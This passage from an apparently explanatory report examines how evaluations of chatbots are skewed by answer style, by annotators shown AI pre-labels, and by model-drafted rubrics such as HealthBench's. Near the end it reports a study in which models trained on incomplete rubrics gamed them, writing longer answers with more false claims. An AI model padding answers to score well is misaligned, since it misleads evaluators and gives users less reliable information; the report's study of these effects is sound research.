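Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one style feature, and each γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. LMSYS used four features, which were length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. It divided each difference by the total for the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

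Suppose model P beats model Q 60% of the time. The log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, which gives P a lead of 70 rating points. If P usually writes longer answers, and such a difference adds an estimated 0.3 to the log-odds, based on the votes on all models, about 0.105 remains for P itself. Its lead shrinks to 18 points, and its predicted win rate is 53% when the two answers are equally long.

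The regression can separate a model's strength from its style because no model formats every answer the same way. If model P usually writes longer answers than model Q, the regression checks whether P wins less often when its answers are no longer than Q's. But P's answers may also be worse in those cases. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it planned randomized trials.

In LMSYS's results, length mattered far more than formatting. An answer longer by one standard deviation had about 28% higher odds of winning (a coefficient of 0.249), while lists, headings and bold type each raised the odds by only 2–3%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, since longer answers tend to contain more lists. When it controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

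*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to votes on answers about images. The length coefficient was 0.46 for requests to describe a picture and 0.19 for homework questions. A longer description can include more of the picture, but the answer to a homework problem is usually right or wrong at any length.

LMSYS's successor later extended the controls to emoji and emotional tone, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes.

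### Bold type and varied vocabulary in the French votes

The French government launched the voting site Compar:IA in October 2024. Visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots, continue the conversation if they like, and then vote. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. They measured only the text on the screen when the person voted.

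The table shows how much an answer's odds of winning rose when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after controlling for which models wrote the two answers.

| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
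| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, a standard deviation more bold type in one of them raises its odds by 19%, from 1 to 1 to 1.19 to 1, which gives it about 54% of the votes (1.19 ÷ 2.19). At 11%, it would get about 53%. For a model that would already win 60% of the time, a 19% increase raises the odds from 1.5 to about 1.79, and its share of the votes to 64%.

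The figure for bold type falls from column to column because answers with a lot of bold also tend to be long and to have headings and lists. When a feature is tested alone, its figure includes the effects of everything that usually comes with it. The last column covers only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available, but this doesn't explain the drop, because bold type came out at 20.4% on those same votes before Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language.

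Their measure of vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, which hardly depends on the answer's length. Its link to votes, like that of bold type, held up well when they changed the analysis. AI rewriting also made the vocabulary of personal stories more varied in van Nuenen's study, described in the previous section, so voters may be rewarding another habit of chatbots. But they may equally be rewarding precise writing, because technical terms and details of the topic also raise the measure.

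### Whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate

Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st.

Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the rankings with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. For the 38 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests, the index had a correlation of 0.717 with the raw ranking, 0.703 with the formatting-adjusted ranking and 0.635 with the fully adjusted one. The formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly less than the raw one with all seven measures they tried, though every difference was small enough to be chance. Anyone who already considers GPT-5.3 a strong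 model will find the adjusted ranking more believable, but the index had no matching score for GPT-5.3, so the comparison can't show whether its rise was deserved.

Models with higher raw ratings also formatted more (a correlation of 0.60). If stronger models organize their answers better, controlling for formatting takes away some of the credit they earned. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings both with and without the adjustment. Zilinskas is affiliated with Compar:IA, which applies style control by default, so they aren't defending the site's own choice.

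### From a slight preference to a model's habit

If voters really did prefer the extra bold type, training on even a 54 to 46 split in their votes, with the first section's penalty strength of 0.1, would multiply the odds of the bolder answer by about 5.7 (1.19 to the tenth power). With the 11% figure, the odds would be multiplied by about 2.8.

A very small amount of data can make a reward model favor lists. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on preference labels after removing every example that contained a list. Given pairs of answers that differed only in whether they had a list, it chose the list 51% of the time. They then added labels in which the answer with the list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, and trained a new model. It chose the list 77.5% of the time.

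Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly observed how votes changed models in *RSI Arena*. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, and people compared the chatbots' answers blind. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three days to improve it, without being told that length mattered.

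The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had been the lowest rated. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating went from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. Much of this was probably real improvement, because an answer of 61 tokens is often too short to be useful. The votes didn't lead to longer answers from every chatbot. The one trained by GPT-6 Astra shortened its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and remained level with the reference model.

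### Three explanations and their predictions

People may prefer formatted answers because bold type and headings make the main points easier to find and let someone looking for one fact skip the rest.

Readers may also take formatting as a sign of effort. A person who writes a document with headings and neat lists has usually put some effort into it, so readers may assume the same of a chatbot, although a chatbot can format a bad answer as easily as a good one.

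The remaining possibility is that chatbots have taught people to expect formatting, so that a plain answer seems unfinished. The preference for formatting is part of the feedback loop only if this explanation is correct.

The explanations predict different things about AI-naive raters, meaning people with little or no experience of AI text, and about how the preference changes.

| Explanation | AI-naive raters | Experienced users | Over time |
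|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting helps readers | Prefer it from the start | Prefer it about as much | Steady, if the questions stay similar |
| Formatting signals effort | Prefer it strongly | Prefer it less, once they learn that it costs a chatbot nothing | Falls as people gain experience |
| Chatbots taught people to expect it | Have little or no preference | Prefer it strongly | Rises with exposure, then follows changes in the models' style |

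Someone casting a first vote on a voting site in 2026 may have used ChatGPT for years. Chen and colleagues found that people who came to Chatbot Arena later judged unchanged models more harshly from their first vote. Researchers therefore need to ask raters about their experience with AI instead of counting their votes. More than one explanation can be true at once, and a learned expectation could hide a fall in the value of formatting as a signal.

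### Evidence that formatting helps or signals effort

Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved, on average, how well people learned from teaching materials. Their own results partly fit this. Bold type was associated with 35% higher odds of winning a vote when the request was for a summary and 39% higher odds when it was for advice, but had no clear association in translation, where it has little use. However, they sorted the requests with rough keyword rules, and about a third fitted no category.

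A fairer test keeps the content the same and changes only the formatting. Soumik (2026) did this in *Judging the Judges* with 30 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was in plain prose and the other used markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose the formatted version 57% of the time. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs. With so few choices, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the result is compatible with no preference.

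Four of the five AI judges were much more one-sided on the same pairs, choosing the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. If developers replace human raters with judges like those four, new models may learn a much stronger preference for formatting than these two people had.

Longer conversations on Compar:IA give some support to the idea that formatting is a signal. When people voted after a single question, a standard deviation more bold type went with 30% higher odds of winning the vote, compared with only 7% when they voted after two or more. By then they had seen how each chatbot followed instructions and handled corrections, and may have relied less on appearances. The figure for vocabulary variety, which a person notices only by reading, hardly changed. But people choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different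 questions or be more patient readers.

*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the platform, warns that some visitors may judge by length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers carefully. Visitors who only skim would favour formatted answers under any of the three explanations.

### Evidence that chatbots taught people the preference

Teachers already gave longer essays higher grades in the 1960s, so raters' preference for longer answers need not have come from chatbots. Bold type and bullet points are a better test of whether chatbots have changed raters' standards, because chatbots use them so heavily in ordinary conversation.

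The French votes are dated, so they could show whether the taste for bold type has grown, but Zilinskas and colleagues don't report their coefficients by date. They resampled the votes by calendar week to check how uncertain the overall estimates were, which doesn't reveal a trend. A researcher could estimate the coefficient for bold type in each quarter, but the public data don't identify users, so a rise could come from new visitors instead of a change in returning ones.

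Comparing studies from different years doesn't solve the problem. The French coefficients are on a different scale from Chatbot Arena's, so the larger figure for bold type in 2026 is not evidence that raters have come to like it more. Huang and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's method, and their estimates appear below beside those from 2024.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round, 2026 | RSI Arena, second round, 2026 |
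|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Lists had much larger coefficients in 2026, and the 95% intervals in both rounds exclude the 2024 value. A learned taste for lists would produce this increase, but differences in the voters and models could easily explain it too. The coefficient for bold type, for example, went from 0.223 to about zero between two rounds in the same month, too quickly for people's taste to have changed. The two rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, on different versions of the chatbots, and many of the first round's voters were at an AI research conference.

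Company guidelines that tell hired raters to reward clear structure, mentioned in the first section, could produce the same preference without changing anyone's taste. They are unlikely to explain votes on public sites, where visitors give only an overall preference.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that instructions can affect how strongly an AI judge favors longer answers. In one dataset, GPT-4 had scored answers on named qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the winning answers were on average 13% longer than the losing ones. In another, where GPT-4 had given only a general preference, they were 36% longer. The datasets contained different answers, so the instructions may not account for the whole gap. A company could test how guidelines affect people by giving randomly chosen raters a version that mentions formatting and comparing their labels with other raters' labels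 on the same answers.

Some people also seem to be reacting against heavy formatting. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes discussions among software developers about chatbots that answer casual questions with bullet points and add bold headings nobody asked for. Five readers interviewed for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) listed the features that made them suspect a scientific text was AI-assisted, and bullet lists were among them. Raters who recognize bullet points as a sign of AI may give lower scores to answers that use them, much as some people turned against "delve".

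That reaction is hard to find in the votes. Among the highest-rated models on Compar:IA, more bold type was still associated with 13.5% higher odds of winning, while more lists were associated with 5.4% lower odds. Voters may be tired of lists, or the best models may already use as many as an answer needs.

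## Annotators who are shown a model's labels first

Many annotators now check labels, known as pre-labels, that a model has already given the data. They often accept a pre-label where they would have chosen differently on their own, especially when a question has no clear answer. This can make a model look more accurate than it is, even if the annotators' own standards haven't changed.

### Labels for conversations about vaccines

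For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowdworkers. Most of the experiment used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about COVID-19. For each quote, annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for a speaker whose relatives had influenced a health decision. Five people annotated each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

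A control group worked without AI labels. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels in a list headed "Suggested tags", in a list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or already highlighted in the answer form. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the first version twice, once with labels from Meta's Llama 3.1 and once with GPT-4's labels on 200 quotes from conversations in Boston.

In the control group, a majority of annotators gave 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. In the groups that saw GPT-4's suggestions on the screen, a majority gave 81–87% of them. Highlighting had the strongest effect on unanimity. The five annotators unanimously gave 38% of GPT-4's labels when the form highlighted them, compared with 8% in the control group.

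Annotators in the control group, who saw no suggestions, applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of 200 quotes, making it the rarest of three labels for people's personal motives. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions in a list applied it to 19, which tied it for second place. A health department that relied on the assisted labels might conclude that data mattered much more to these residents than it would if it used the control group's labels.

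The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. Schroeder and colleagues treated the control group's majority labels as the truth, but crowdworkers can overlook a theme, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The community workers who devised the labels had also applied them to quotes from the conversations. Comparing both sets of crowd labels with the community workers' labels could show whether the suggestions had moved people closer to an informed reading.

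The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators of the New York quotes took an average of 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions were more confident but did no better on questions that checked whether they understood the task. A team that asks annotators how sure they are may therefore mistake confidence that came from the suggestions for better work.

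### Telling annotators that the labels came from AI

Annotators found the suggestions about equally helpful and accurate whether or not the heading mentioned AI, and they adopted most of the labels in both cases. In 2025, people who saw the heading "Suggested tags" may have assumed anyway that a model had written the tags. The experiment didn't include suggestions attributed to a person, so it can't show whether annotators would have trusted those more or less.

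Telling raters about the AI's errors may be more useful than telling them its name. In an experiment with the tissue samples described earlier, Vicente and Matute told some people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements are equivalent, people who read about the errors were less inclined to follow bad recommendations.

People's existing opinion of AI also affects how they check its work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. About 1,200 participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI at least a week before. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, while sceptics caught more but also rejected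 more correct figures.

Neither an early run of errors nor a bonus for the most accurate participants made people more careful. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work gave them a reason to agree with the AI, and they rejected fewer suggestions. As a result, they missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the others).

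Participants caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures but only 31% of errors they could catch only by applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure. Everyone saw suggestions, so there was no comparison group, and the lower rate may just mean the rules were hard to apply. Still, a reviewer who catches obvious mistakes can easily approve a label based on the wrong criterion.

### How assisted labels inflate a model's score

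Suppose that a model and unaided annotators agree on 60 of 100 yes-or-no items. New annotators see the model's answers and adopt them on 40% of the 40 disputed items. That adds 16 items, so agreement rises to 76, and the model seems 16 points better without having changed. If p is the agreement without suggestions and s is the share of disputed labels that annotators adopt,

new agreement = p + s(1 − p).

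The assisted labels also distort comparisons with other models. In the table, model A supplied the suggestions, and all three invented models agreed equally well with the unaided annotators. The 16 changed labels are spread evenly over the disputed items.

| Model | Disputed items where it gives A's answer | Agreement with unaided annotators | Agreement with annotators who saw A's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
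| A | 40 of 40 | 60 | 76 |
| B | 30 of 40 | 60 | 68 |
| C | 10 of 40 | 60 | 52 |

Model B usually makes the same choices as A, so it gains 12 items and loses 4, while Model C loses 12 and gains 4. A company choosing between B and C on these labels would pick B because it resembles A.

Real models do resemble each other in this way. Schroeder and colleagues measured agreement with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

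where P is the share of the model's labels that appear in the reference labels, and R is the share of the reference labels that the model found. A perfect match scores 1. GPT-4 and Llama had an average F1 of 0.62 with each other, higher than either had with the unaided crowd. Test data that annotators prepared with GPT-4's help would probably flatter Llama as well.

| Model | Average F1 against unaided labels | Average F1 against labels made with its own suggestions |
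|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Scores rose most where the model and the unaided crowd had disagreed. GPT-4's F1 for "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its F1 for "Discussion of post-pandemic future" stayed at 0.81. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's interpretation of the first label may have differed from the crowd's. If so, the assisted annotators were applying GPT-4's interpretation.

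Careful developers don't test a model on labels it helped to make, but a team can easily mistake such labels for human data when a person has reviewed and approved each one. If the team then trains a new model on them, the new model learns some of the old model's answers as though people had supplied them. This can happen even if the annotators' own standards haven't changed.

The formula also gives a rough measure of how much the suggestions changed the crowd's labels. If people kept every suggested label they would have given anyway, the rise from 40% to 81–87% means that the majority adopted 68–78% of the suggested labels it would not otherwise have given. This percentage isn't comparable with L in the loop model, because L describes an effect that lasts after the AI is removed.

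Showing annotators a model's label can also change the majority's label more than it changes each person's. Majority voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it can amplify an influence that everyone shares. Suppose five annotators decide independently, and each has a 40% chance of giving a certain label. At least three of them will give it 32% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 70%, the majority will give the label 84% of the time. The suggestion has raised each annotator's chance by 30 percentage points and the majority's by 52.

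Showing annotators the same suggested labels makes them agree more with each other. Research teams often report this agreement as a sign of quality, so labels can look most reliable when the suggestions have influenced them most.

### Policy experts and the model's list of topics

Crowdworkers might be easier to sway than specialists. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four international policy experts label transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert assigned topics from an agreed list of 20 to the paragraphs of two transcripts, one with suggestions from a GPT-4 model and one without.

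The experts' agreement with the model, corrected for chance, averaged 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. It was higher with suggestions on all four transcripts, by about 9 to 48 points.

Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked much faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words per minute instead of 96, excluding one expert who was interrupted. The gains varied widely. One expert sped up by only 18%, while another worked nearly four times as fast. The experts had to label long transcripts paragraph by paragraph, so existing highlights may have saved them more work than they saved people judging a short quote.

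Choi and colleagues had drawn up the list of topics in an earlier stage of the study. Two experts, working alone, found 14 and 21 topics in their transcripts and combined them into a list of 27. The other two started with 22 topics from the model, mostly grouped or removed these instead of adding their own, and finished with 12.

All four then negotiated the final list of 20 topics. Five of these, which the unaided pair had considered important, had no counterpart in the model's list. One was policing and surveillance, which took up only about 6% of the first set of transcripts, but the experts firmly defended including it. This is a small case study, with two people in each group, and the groups had read different transcripts. Some of the shortening was also probably sensible, since several of the model's topics overlapped.

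Working from the model's list can have a more lasting effect than copying its labels, because the list defines what later annotators look for. An expert who wrongly accepts one label mislabels one paragraph. If the list omits policing and surveillance, nobody can assign that label to any paragraph, including annotators who have never seen the model's output. Annotators then keep applying the model's criteria after the model is no longer used, because the criteria are in the instructions, even though nobody has learned them. The same can happen when a model drafts the reference answers or marking guides that graders use.

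Suggestions can also cause people to miss things that an agreed labelling scheme covers. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, a 2021 study of experts tagging medical terms, measured the share of less obvious terms they found. From the first stage of the study to the second, this share rose by 4% on average among experts who worked without suggestions and fell by 12% among those who had them. Every expert without suggestions tagged a mention of a blood clot in the heart's right ventricle, compared with 46% of those with suggestions. A missing suggestion is harder to catch than a wrong one because nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

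### Annotators who kept rejecting suggestions

Some experiments have had more favourable results. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students label German tweets as supporting, opposing, merely mentioning or being unrelated to the government's measures against the pandemic. One group worked without suggestions. Another saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. A third saw suggestions from a model that also learned from each student's own labels as they worked.

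The students without suggestions matched the experts' labels on 71% of the test tweets, compared with 91% and 83% for the two groups with suggestions. But the researchers had taken the test tweets from the same 200 they used to build the model, and its suggestions to the group that scored 91% were right on 97% of the test tweets. A student in that group who accepted every suggestion would have scored 97%, so the improvement is weak evidence that the students were thinking critically.

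The students' corrections are better evidence. The model had been right on only 68% of the tweets held back from its training, so the students must have seen many wrong suggestions. In the second group, for example, they changed 99 tweets from "comment" to "unrelated". They accepted about 70% of the suggestions in both rounds, so they didn't become more trusting with practice. However, the new tweets had no expert labels, so nobody knows how many wrong suggestions the students accepted.

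The source of the suggestions may matter as much as the students' vigilance. The German model had learned from experts who wrote the guidelines, so its suggestions gave beginners a human standard to follow. GPT-4 received instructions and a list of labels but no labelled examples, and its suggestions reflected its own interpretation of the instructions and labels. Pre-labels can improve a beginner's work if the model has learned the intended standard.

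*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) also reports little harm. Its expert annotators accepted only 54–56% of the suggestions, and their labels were distributed much like those of people who worked without suggestions. The paper calls the bias negligible, but when annotators received suggestions from models trained on their own earlier labels, those models pulled them in different directions. Label distributions can look similar despite that kind of influence, because changes to individual labels can cancel out.

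### Experts who scored before seeing the AI's score

Annotators can also give their own judgement first and see the model's afterwards. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, they saw an AI system's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores were deliberately wrong by at least two points on a five-point scale.

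The analysis covers 26 of these planted errors. Experts disagreed with the AI's score in 44% of these cases, compared with 10% of the cases where it was about right. They noticed 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. Experts missed many of the bad scores, but they rarely moved their own scores towards them. They revised 21% of their scores on the planted items, and only 17% of those revisions (about 11 of the 312 scores) moved towards the planted score and away from the reference.

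The experts were influenced far less than participants in the vaccine experiment, probably in part because they had already committed to a score. But they also had teaching experience and a direct warning, which Schroeder's crowdworkers lacked, so the order of the steps may not fully explain the difference.

The AI also flagged things that the experts had missed. In a video on meiosis, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. All 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI caught the mistake. Dong and colleagues count up to 16 cases in which the AI may have caught something the group overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled texts by characteristics of their speakers, likewise showed annotators the model's labels only after their first judgement. The model found some examples that people had missed, such as an Italian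 speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

On the videos' unaltered items, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's scores. But the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments. Against references based only on the experts' blind scores, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points. No group scored the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the improvement could come from taking a second look. The experts also agreed more with each other in the second round, which Dong and colleagues treat as independent evidence that the system helps. But as in the vaccine experiment, a shared suggestion can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

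### After the suggestions disappear

All of these effects occurred while people could see the model's labels or a list based on them. Only the tissue experiments clearly tested people after a biased AI had stopped making suggestions, and those participants kept making some of its errors for at least a few minutes.

The order of work in the policy study provides weak, unplanned evidence on whether a model's suggestions still influence experts once they are removed. Two of the experts labelled one transcript with suggestions and then another without them. Their unaided agreement with the model averaged 44.3%, almost the same as the 43.4% for the two who had worked unaided first, as one would expect if the influence ended with the suggestions. But the 44.3% is an average of only two scores, 59.6% and 29.0%, on different transcripts, so it means little. The experts who worked unaided first had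 also used the model's topics in the previous stage, so they weren't a clean comparison group.

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first reviewed a model's labels for the emotions in 40 pieces of text, then assigned labels without seeing the model's. The annotators' agreement with each other and with the model fell only slightly from 70–80%, and the work took about 50% longer. The model's labels may have had little influence on them. Or the annotators may have learned to label emotions as the model did and kept doing so, particularly as they had no formal definitions to follow. A third annotator who had never seen the model's labels would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

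Even a proper test would have to rule out changes in annotators' effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues cite research by Wu and others that found people felt less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone after working with AI. Bored annotators might make more mistakes but, as with inattention in the tissue task, these mistakes shouldn't all shift their labels toward the model's.

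A small addition to Schroeder and colleagues' experiment could check this. Every annotator could finish by labeling 20 new quotes without suggestions. If people who had seen GPT-4's labels still chose "Basing decisions on data" more often than the control group, they would have come to understand the label the way GPT-4 applies it.

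## Reference answers and rubrics written with a model's help

A reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of points to award or deduct, influences the score of every answer graded with it, whereas a pre-label influences the judgement of one item. Suppose a model drafts a rubric for a medical question and a human editor leaves in an unnecessary requirement to list side effects. If a laboratory then tests 50 chatbots on the question, every chatbot that omits the list loses points, even if the graders never saw the model's draft.

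### How HealthBench scores an answer

Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of health advice, in May 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations. The doctors helped define the evaluation criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked the automated grader against human judgement, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Each conversation has its own rubric. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark.

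Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote two of these criteria. In one rubric, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections. In another, it loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and

score = points for the criteria met ÷ maximum possible points.

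An answer with no mistakes that earns 12 of 30 possible points therefore scores 40%.

Agnoli and colleagues found that, on 3,000 examples graded by physicians, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with each other (average F1 of 0.707, against 0.681). GPT-4.1 therefore applies the rubrics about as physicians would, but this comparison doesn't test whether the rubrics contain the right criteria. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting one criterion above another.

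### Doctors' answers compared with the models'

OpenAI also had doctors write answers and graded them with the rubrics. Doctors who worked without AI got the lowest scores. Doctors who were given answers from September 2024 models could improve them. By April 2025, the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the doctors, who could not improve on these models' answers. OpenAI reports scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 41.8% for o1 and 59.8% for o3.

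The simplest explanation is that the models got better. GPT-4o and o3 were scored with the same rubrics, so doctors' standards can't have changed between the two scores. The doctors' edits had earned points by adding things to the models' answers, and presumably stopped helping once the models included those things themselves.

The low scores of the unaided doctors are harder to interpret. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't usually write chat-style answers, and doctors also tend to be brief. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, clinicians' reference answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

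Brief answers do badly on HealthBench mainly because of what they leave out. Agnoli and colleagues graded the summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries averaged 283 words and earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. *Cura 1T* (2026) likewise reports that the model Kimi K2.6 lost points mostly by omitting required content and less often by triggering a deduction.

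The doctors who wrote the rubrics may have learned to expect this much content from chatbots. By 2024 a doctor could have read hundreds of chatbot answers that ended with warning signs and advice on follow-up, and come to see answers without them as incomplete. If that doctor wrote a rubric, colleagues who answered in their usual way would lose points under a standard that came partly from AI. But a doctor who had never used a chatbot could also want warning signs in an answer.

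Doctors seem to prefer the models' answers even without HealthBench's rubrics. The preliminary survey *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* found that physicians ranked GPT-4's answers first, Meta AI's second and other physicians' last. OpenAI has since announced that physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant above physician-written answers on five criteria, including completeness. The healthcare technology newsletter AI-Rx suspects that such ratings measure communication more than clinical reasoning. As with the writers who preferred AI's version of their opinions, these rankings and ratings don't show where the preference came from.

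OpenAI could test the explanation by asking two groups of otherwise similar doctors, one with little experience of chatbots and one with a lot, to write rubrics for the same conversations. If chatbots had changed the experienced group's standard, that group's rubrics should give more points for the extras that chatbots usually add, and the unaided doctors' answers should score worse on them than on the other group's rubrics.

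### Whether rubrics reward length

Rubric scores often rise with answer length. *MDIA* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that was tested on HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's later test based on clinicians' chats. Answers under 2,000 characters scored 0.47 on average, compared with 0.68 for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and 0.71 for 4,000 to 5,000. The short answers may have been to different kinds of questions, but *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same cases. Scores again rose with length, although the instructions could also have changed the answers' content.

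OpenAI added a correction for length to HealthBench Professional. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula as

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2000),

where s is the original score from 0 to 1, ℓ is the answer's length in characters, and c is 0.0000294. Every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 therefore cost about 2.9 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5 falls from 67.94 to 57.76, which implies that its answers averaged about 5,500 characters.

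A rubric with many minor points can favour long answers even if the grader has no bias towards length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with all six model judges. But one model's answers averaged about 520 characters and another's about 230, and their mean scores were almost the same (0.868 and 0.875). The judges were rewarding the number of criteria an answer met, and within a question the longer answers usually met more.

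This matters more when developers use rubrics for training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on incomplete rubrics wrote much longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. Longer answers were associated with meeting criteria that asked for content, but not with meeting criteria that asked the model to avoid something. But in *Health-SCORE* (2026), training with rubrics shortened a model's answers from an average of 683 tokens to 364, or to 425 when physician-written rubrics were the reward.

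### References that began as GPT-4's drafts

Human annotators often write a reference by revising a model's draft. *CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test how well models criticize other models' answers. GPT-4 drafted most of the critiques and corrected answers, and human annotators reviewed and revised them. GPT-4 then graded other models' critiques on a scale from 1 to 10, with the human-revised reference fixed at 8.

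Lan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's drafts "inevitably influenced" the annotators on open-ended tasks such as general chat. They didn't measure the influence, which would have required other annotators to write critiques from scratch.

GPT-4 got the highest overall score, 7.81, followed by Claude Instant with 6.45. This could be because the references favoured GPT-4's way of criticizing and GPT-4 was also the judge, or because GPT-4 was the best critic. Two other results support the second explanation. GPT-4 also came first on maths and coding tasks, where the researchers could check the corrected answer against a known solution or run the code. On open-ended corrections, Claude Instant scored slightly higher than GPT-4 (7.72 to 7.69), although GPT-4 had drafted those references too.

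The references made the grading more accurate. GPT-4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.66 with the reference and 0.47 without it. GPT-3.5 hardly benefited (0.17 with the reference and 0.16 without). A reference written partly by a model can be useful, but a judge that depends on it will also pass on whatever the annotators failed to change in the model's text.

Lan and colleagues plan to replace a reference whenever a newer model such as Claude 3 produces a better one. If the people who decide what counts as better have worked with GPT-4's drafts, the new references could keep some of GPT-4's criteria even after its text has been replaced.

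Model judges don't always follow a reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave them deliberately wrong reference answers to factual questions, and the judges often failed to apply those that conflicted with what they had learned in training. This limits the damage from a wrong reference, but the same judge may also disregard a correct one. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), references seemed to make model judges less likely to favour their own answers. This effect would probably be weaker if the reference had started as the judge's own draft.

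### People form criteria while they grade

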